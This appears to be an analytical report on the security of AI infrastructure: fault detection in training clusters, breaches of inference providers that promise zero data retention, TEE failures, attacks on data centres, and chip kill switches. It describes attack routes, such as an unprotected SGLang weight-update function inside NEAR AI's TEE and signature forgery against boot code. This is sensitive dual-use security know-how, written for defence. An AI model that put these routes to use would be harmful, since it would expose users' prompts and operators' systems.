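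Screening often misses errors that appear only with particular data. Zheng and colleagues found that standard tests missed more than 60% of ByteDance's defective GPUs. Lei and colleagues ran the vendor's tests on eight faulty machines and caught two. All eight had passed earlier screening, so their faults were harder than usual to detect.

Replay repeats the real work instead. Google used it for the first Gemini models. By Gemini 2.5, its system checked the numbers from each run for suspicious values and reran the calculations that produced them. On earlier runs, Google sometimes needed many hours to find the faulty machine and then had to repeat many steps that might have been corrupted.

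ByteDance can find one bad server among many with two rounds of replay. In an example with 24 servers, numbered 0 to 23, engineers first divide them into six groups of consecutive numbers and run the same work on each group. The group with servers 12 to 15 gives a wrong result. In the second round, they regroup the servers by taking every sixth one, and the group with servers 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only server 13 is in both failing groups. However, a rare fault may not show up in either round.

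Zheng and colleagues developed a newer method, which splits the cluster into two halves and gives both the same data. It compares fingerprints of the values that pass between groups of layers, which slows training by less than 4%. ByteDance can usually remove the suspect group and resume training within an hour. The method found every confirmed defective GPU in the researchers' comparison, but the comparison favored it because ByteDance used the same method to confirm defects. When the researchers introduced faults on purpose, it found 91% of them.

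Replay works only if healthy machines always give identical results. Computers round numbers after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. ByteDance therefore fixes the order of all calculations and messages, and reports a change in speed of less than 0.01%. The audits for tampering that Banerjee and Aarne propose also depend on exactly repeatable training. ByteDance's experience suggests that a company can achieve much of this repeatability within its own cluster if it rewrites some of its software.

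### Duplicate computation

Doing every calculation twice on different chips would catch nearly all random errors, but it would take twice the hardware. Ma and colleagues suggest a method that needs less, for clusters that train many copies of a model on different data. They would add one extra copy that repeats the work of each of the others in turn, one per step, and compares the gradients. With 64 copies, this would add about 1.6% to the hardware and check each copy once every 64 steps.

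When the Ironwood chip's vector unit, which handles operations other than matrix multiplication, is briefly idle, the hardware checks a recent calculation by repeating it on neighbouring circuits. Jouppi and colleagues report no loss of speed, and the checks found defective chips that every other test had missed.

To save memory, training software throws away some intermediate results and computes them again when it needs them for the gradients. Lei and colleagues take a fingerprint of the results each time and compare the two fingerprints. This method found 12 of their 18 incidents.

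### A checksum for matrix multiplication

A checksum tests a matrix product without repeating it. Suppose a chip has to multiply A by B:

| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| B | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
| Correct product | 19, 22 | 43, 50 |

The chip adds up each row of B, which gives 11 and 15, then multiplies A by these two sums. The first row gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41, and the second gives 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. These must equal the row totals of the product, and they do, because 19 + 22 = 41 and 43 + 50 = 93.

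Suppose a faulty circuit computes 4 × 8 as 33, so the last entry of the product becomes 51 instead of 50. The second row then adds up to 94 instead of 93, and the second column adds up to 73 instead of 72. The error must be where that row and column meet, and subtracting 1 from that entry corrects it.

The row check adds little computation for large matrices. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes 4,096³ multiplications, while the check takes 4,096², or one for every 4,096 in the main calculation. The check can miss errors that cancel out, such as one entry that is too high by 1 and another in the same row that is too low by 1.

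Rounding is a bigger problem for checksums. AI models often use a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so it stores 1,003 as 1,004. After thousands of such roundings, the two totals that a checksum compares disagree even on a chip with no fault. Ma and colleagues tried checksums on their faulty servers and found them unreliable.

GPUs add up each entry of a matrix product in a 32-bit format, then round it to 16 bits. Lei and colleagues built a system that computes the checksum before this rounding, while the values are more precise. In tests with artificial errors, it detected errors about 10,000 times smaller than a checksum on the rounded results could. If a checksum looks wrong, the system repeats that part of the calculation while the GPU is idle and reports a fault only if the results differ.

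| Method | Reported or estimated cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Test time on each machine | Misses faults that depend on real data |
| Replay | Under 4% for Zheng and colleagues' first stage | Usually starts only after something looks wrong |
| Duplicate computation | Double for everything, about 1.6% for one extra copy in 64 | A partial version checks only a sample |
| Checksums with comparison of repeated work | 0.86% in production, up to 2.6% in tests | Leaves some operations unchecked |

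Lei and colleagues reached the 0.86% figure by checking only a sample of the matrix products. An operator can check more of them, but this takes more computation.

These methods are meant to detect accidental errors. Like ECC, the checksums use no secret, so an attacker who controls the training software could get past them or switch them off. Replay on a separate machine is harder to defeat, unless the attacker controls that machine too.

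## What incidents, disputes and expert reviews show

Operators can count failed memory chips, but successful attacks are harder to count because a careful thief triggers no error message and a company that discovers a theft may not disclose it. Public knowledge comes from a few incidents and from experts who have examined companies' defences. An incident proves that a particular kind of failure can happen, while experts can judge a whole company, though only from what they were able to see.

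### The security levels of OpenAI and Anthropic

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. The rating is an expert judgement that the newspaper received second-hand. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, attributes it to two unnamed people familiar with the matter and adds that Reuters could not verify it. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, instead puts both companies below SL3.

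Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither is fully at SL3. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told it that the companies could do much more and that the government should require them to.

Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a fair objection, but it doesn't show that the rating is too low, because an outside reviewer can miss weaknesses as easily as secret defences.

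The broader conclusion that these companies could not reliably stop a capable state has better support than the finer distinction between "at" and "just below" SL3, which depends on the unnamed sources. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put state attackers who use previously unknown flaws outside the scope of its safeguards. It added that no frontier developer could stop them, although Anthropic presumably knows much less about its competitors' security than about its own. None of this is evidence that anyone has stolen either company's weights.

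### Fake secrets in two million prompts

There is much more direct evidence about users' data. Many companies that run AI models promise zero data retention (ZDR), meaning they do not routinely store prompts and answers after processing a request. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the security company Dragos tested such promises by putting fake secrets into two million prompts. The test found three breached providers, stolen prompts and ZDR settings that had been ignored.

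Each prompt contained a unique web address and a fake key to an empty Amazon cloud account. If someone tried the key, the team could tell which prompt that person had read. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, writes that the test ran from July to November 2026 and that the earliest breach happened in mid-July. None of the three providers knew about the intruders until Dragos told them.

*OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a summary of the case by the news site anoni.net, reports that intruders at one provider took every request the team sent during several short periods, and that someone tested some of the keys within hours. It also reports that the requests stolen at the other two providers included some marked ZDR.

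Other leaks happened without a break-in, through some online marketplaces where the seller with the lowest price handles each request and can read it by switching on a log. Dragos traced some of these sellers to what looked like home internet connections. These sellers tried to log in to the team's test servers with the passwords they had found.

The team also found that one Chinese AI laboratory's systems had collected web addresses from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and from about two-thirds of those marked ZDR or "no data collection". MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, later acknowledged that its security monitoring had saved links from forwarded requests, including ZDR requests, and opened some of them. It said it had found no other disclosure of prompts or answers to third parties. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told customers to treat any secrets they had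 sent to three of those models as exposed.

An attempt to use a fake key is very strong evidence that the prompt containing it leaked. But a prompt can leak without anyone trying the key, because a thief may want only the text, so the three breaches are a minimum. The method also can't always locate a leak, since a request may pass through several companies that can each read all of it.

OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many model providers, acted on the findings. On 22 November, the company announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three providers and removed 125 endpoints (each is one provider's entry point for one model) from ZDR eligibility. It removed some endpoints as a precaution, so not every removal reflects a broken promise. OpenRouter found no breach of its own systems. It is adapting the fake-secret test for regular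 use and checking whether providers pass requests on to third parties. An endpoint must pass validation before it regains ZDR status.

### Which leaks a TEE could have prevented

A TEE should stop an intruder on the host from reading prompts, but only if the operator has switched it on. OpenRouter did not name the providers it dropped, but Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that one was apparently Phala, which sells only TEE-based inference. The breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and the intruder got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. Miller concludes that a properly used TEE should have stopped the attack.

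At NEAR AI, another provider of confidential inference, an attacker got inside the trusted execution environment (TEE). According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, and could have watched requests, including confidential ones, on one server on 8 November. The attacker also downloaded account details for about 100 users. The report acknowledges that confidential computing does not protect against a vulnerability in the software inside the TEE.

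Miller explains that the attack used an administrative function in SGLang that updates weights and can run code contained in incoming data. Operators are supposed to protect this function with a password, but NEAR AI had not set one. A separate program was supposed to block outside requests to the function, but a bug let one through. Volunteer reviewers had noticed the missing password in August. In September they noted that the blocking program was the only protection, but they missed both the bug and the function that could run code.

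The case shows a benefit of publishing the code, since outsiders came close to finding the problem first. But such outside review depends heavily on unpaid work. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software, a 2025 review of the dstack toolkit that NEAR AI and Phala both build on.

| Leak | Could a TEE have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Intruder on Phala's server | Yes, with the developer bypass off |
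| Intruder in NEAR AI's model server | No, the flawed program was inside the TEE |
| Sellers reading request logs | Yes, if the user's software had encrypted each prompt for a verified machine |
| MiniMax's collection of links | Only if customers had checked the approved code and found no such monitoring |

*Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) reports another case that belongs with the last row. The software company Notion disclosed that its supplier Fireworks AI had kept data despite a contract requiring zero data retention (ZDR).

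Kang's group audited six TEE-based inference systems and found nine recurring kinds of failure. In some cases, the check passed even though the service was running a different model or nothing showed that the CPU and the GPU had worked on the same request. The group wants to replace manual review with mathematical proof. It has proved that one small program for running Llama 2 can't create or change files and can write only to a designated private channel. The proof holds for any weights with the right layout, so model size may not be the main obstacle to extending it. Commercial serving programs have far more code and change constantly, which makes a similar proof much harder.

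### Destroyed buildings and lost power

In March 2026 Amazon Web Services reported that drones had hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A strike near a third, in Bahrain, also caused damage. AWS described structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting, and expected a long recovery. At one site, firefighters shut off the main power supply and the backup generators.

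Data can stay confidential after such an attack, because HBM loses its contents without power and a thief who recovers an encrypted disk still needs the key. But no chip feature can replace lost electricity, cooling or network connections. A tamper-responding enclosure could even slow recovery if an explosion triggered its sensors and it erased the keys on accelerators that still worked.

Only working machines somewhere else can restore the service. Suppose a company needs a certain amount of computing capacity and spreads it evenly over n sites. To survive the loss of any one site, the other n − 1 must be able to carry the whole load:

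total capacity = n ÷ (n − 1) × capacity needed

To survive the loss of one site, a company with two sites has to buy twice the capacity it needs, while a company with five has to buy only 25% more. Surviving the loss of two sites at once changes the divisor from n − 1 to n − 2, so a company with three sites would need three times its normal capacity. AWS's customers in the Emirates faced this situation when the strikes impaired two of the region's three groups of data centres. Customers with a copy of their system in another part of the world could move their work there.

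The spare site also needs the weights, the software and the keys before the attack. In September 2025, an accidental battery fire at a South Korean government data centre initially took 647 government systems offline and destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files that had no backup elsewhere. But each extra copy of model weights is also another target for thieves.

Training is harder to move to another site than a service that answers questions. A run that fills an entire site needs another of similar size, and few companies can afford to keep one idle. A company would more likely interrupt less important work elsewhere and restart the run from a checkpoint. It would lose the time needed to set up the new site and any work done after the last checkpoint that was copied out of the damaged building.

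Location affects these risks. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that data centres may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm their rivals. IAPS expects energy shortages and permitting delays to push many sites outside the West, where it considers them especially vulnerable. These are expert assessments, but the strikes in the Gulf make the physical danger much less speculative. Two sites that depend on the same power grid, or lie within range of the same drones, are poor backups for each other.

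### Who can turn a chip off

Governments also want control over accelerators. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and smugglers evade the rules by shipping chips through other countries. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require location verification on exported AI chips. Exporters would have to report chips that had moved to an unauthorised place or user. The bill did not itself require a way to disable the chips.

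A location check can use the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the answer, but this only makes the chip look further away. The check fails if someone extracts the chip's signing key and answers from a computer closer to the server.

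Remote disabling goes further, for instance by making a chip stop working unless it receives a new signed licence every month. Supporters see this as a way to make smuggled or stolen accelerators useless. It would also give governments a way to enforce an agreement on AI development.

NVIDIA set out its opposition in an August 2025 post by its security chief, David Reber, called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* Reber argued that a built-in way to disable chips would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He rejected the comparison with phone features that let owners find or wipe a device remotely, saying those are optional software that owners control. His main historical example was the Clipper chip, a US government project of the 1990s that gave officials a way to decrypt private communications. Researchers found flaws in the chip, and the project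 failed.

NVIDIA has a commercial interest in opposing remote shutdown, since customers abroad may avoid chips that the US government can switch off. Its argument is still strong as far as availability is concerned. An attacker who stole the signing key for a shutdown command, or disrupted the service that issues licences, could stop many clusters at once. Requiring several organisations to approve a shutdown would make abuse harder. But if the chips depend on licences that expire, requiring several organisations to approve each renewal could let any one of them stop the chips by withholding approval.

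The argument is much weaker against location checks alone, because a chip can report its location without accepting a command to stop. In December 2025 NVIDIA confirmed that it had built software that could estimate a chip's location, and that customers could choose whether to install it.

China objects to both tracking and remote shutdown of AI chips. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and American experts' claims that remote shutdown technology was mature. NVIDIA denied that its chips had any such feature. The regulator published no technical proof of a working kill switch, so the summons is evidence only of distrust, though distrust alone can lose a manufacturer customers.

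### Revoked certificates and attestation outages

Confidential computing already gives manufacturers a limited power to stop service. If NVIDIA revokes a GPU's certificate, a customer's verifier should reject that GPU, and the model owner's key service should then withhold the key that decrypts the model's weights. Revocation does not disable the chip, which can still compute for anyone who doesn't require attestation.

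Revocation is the remedy for a stolen signing key, but its side effects depend on which certificate the manufacturer revokes. Revoking one device's certificate ends trust in that device alone, while revoking a certificate higher in the chain could end trust in every chip that depends on it, including thousands that nobody has attacked.

An accidental outage of the attestation service has a similar effect. Machines that already have their keys normally keep running, so the outage affects them only when they restart. At Meta's rate of interruptions, a day-long outage would leave about three of a cluster's 1,200 servers waiting for their keys. If the cluster lost power during the outage, all 1,200 would be waiting. Systems that repeat attestation regularly, as Targon's do, could lose every machine within a few hours.

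An operator can reduce this risk by running its own verifier and keeping recent copies of the signed fingerprints and revocation lists. Accepting older revocation lists lets it keep working through a longer outage, but it may also trust a stolen key for longer. An operator could, for example, normally accept lists up to a day old and require a senior employee's approval for older ones.

### Weaknesses in deployed cryptography

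Certificates, attestation and firmware checks all depend on digital signatures. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which NIST chose to resist attacks by quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

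The US National Security Agency had already warned on 2 December that the discoveries pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, according to Faisal. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, also urged organisations to adopt post-quantum cryptography as soon as possible. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use, according to The Record. This confirmation matters because outside researchers cannot check a result the companies keep secret, but operators cannot learn from it whether a particular accelerator depends on an affected algorithm.

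A software update can usually replace a weak signature scheme, but not the one used by the permanent boot code that makes an accelerator's first check. The manufacturer fixes that code in the silicon, along with the public key or a fingerprint of it, so that attackers can't alter them, but this also prevents the manufacturer from changing them.

An attacker who learns to forge signatures under the scheme in the boot code could install their own firmware, even if the manufacturer has released new firmware that uses a stronger scheme for everything it loads afterwards. The boot code would accept the forged signature before the stronger checks could run.

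Attestation would have the same problem, because a forged manufacturer's signature could certify a device that does not exist, much as TEE.fail used a stolen key to vouch for unprotected machines. Revoking one chip's certificate would not help, because the attacker could forge another.

A chip avoids this if its boot code requires two kinds of signature, since an attacker then has to break both schemes. Caliptra's second version supports post-quantum signatures alongside conventional ones, but this helps only chips that include it. Operators of older accelerators could restrict who can install firmware or have a separate, replaceable security chip check the firmware first. These measures make an attack harder but do not repair the boot code.

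Accelerators bought at the end of 2026 could stay in use until 2029 or 2030, based on Petrie and Aarne's estimate of how long older chips remain useful for frontier development. A buyer should therefore ask which signature schemes the permanent boot code supports, as well as which ones the current firmware uses.

Encrypted data is a more immediate problem, because an attacker can copy it now and read it later. Faisal reports that, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose. If someone has recorded a user's prompts in transit, changing the encryption next year will not protect those prompts. Forging a firmware signature next year, by contrast, would not change what a chip ran today.

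### What 21 experts told IAPS

The IAPS study, which draws partly on interviews with its experts, covers many threats with no publicly known incidents. IAPS identifies side channels, tampering in the hardware supply chain, and the removal of model weights as neglected attack methods. It considers today's AI hardware probably poorly defended against side channels, such as electromagnetic signals that reveal an encryption key. Independent researchers have trouble checking this because manufacturers keep their designs secret.

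IAPS also argues that companies will spend too little on security if the decision is left to them. A stolen model can harm national security and other companies, and the developer doesn't bear all of that harm. Besides a security standard, IAPS recommends government funding for research, moving the supply of key components out of China, and a system for sharing information about incidents and near misses.

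A 2023 case supports the recommendation on incidents. IAPS reports that OpenAI did not notify the authorities after a significant breach that year, because it judged that the attacker had acted alone without links to a foreign government. Most AI companies have no general duty to report such events. A reporting duty would help governments learn more of what companies know, but it would not have uncovered the three breaches that Dragos found, because those providers did not know about them.

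Interviews are good for finding problems that nobody has measured, such as a weak point between two suppliers who each assume the other is responsible. They can't establish how often attacks happen or how likely they are to succeed. The 21 participants are not a random sample of the field, and several may be relying on the same few incidents, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems. Specialists may also overrate the threats they work on. People who know about classified attacks or a company's private failures usually can't describe them, so the experts' public account may be too optimistic about some threats and too vague about others.
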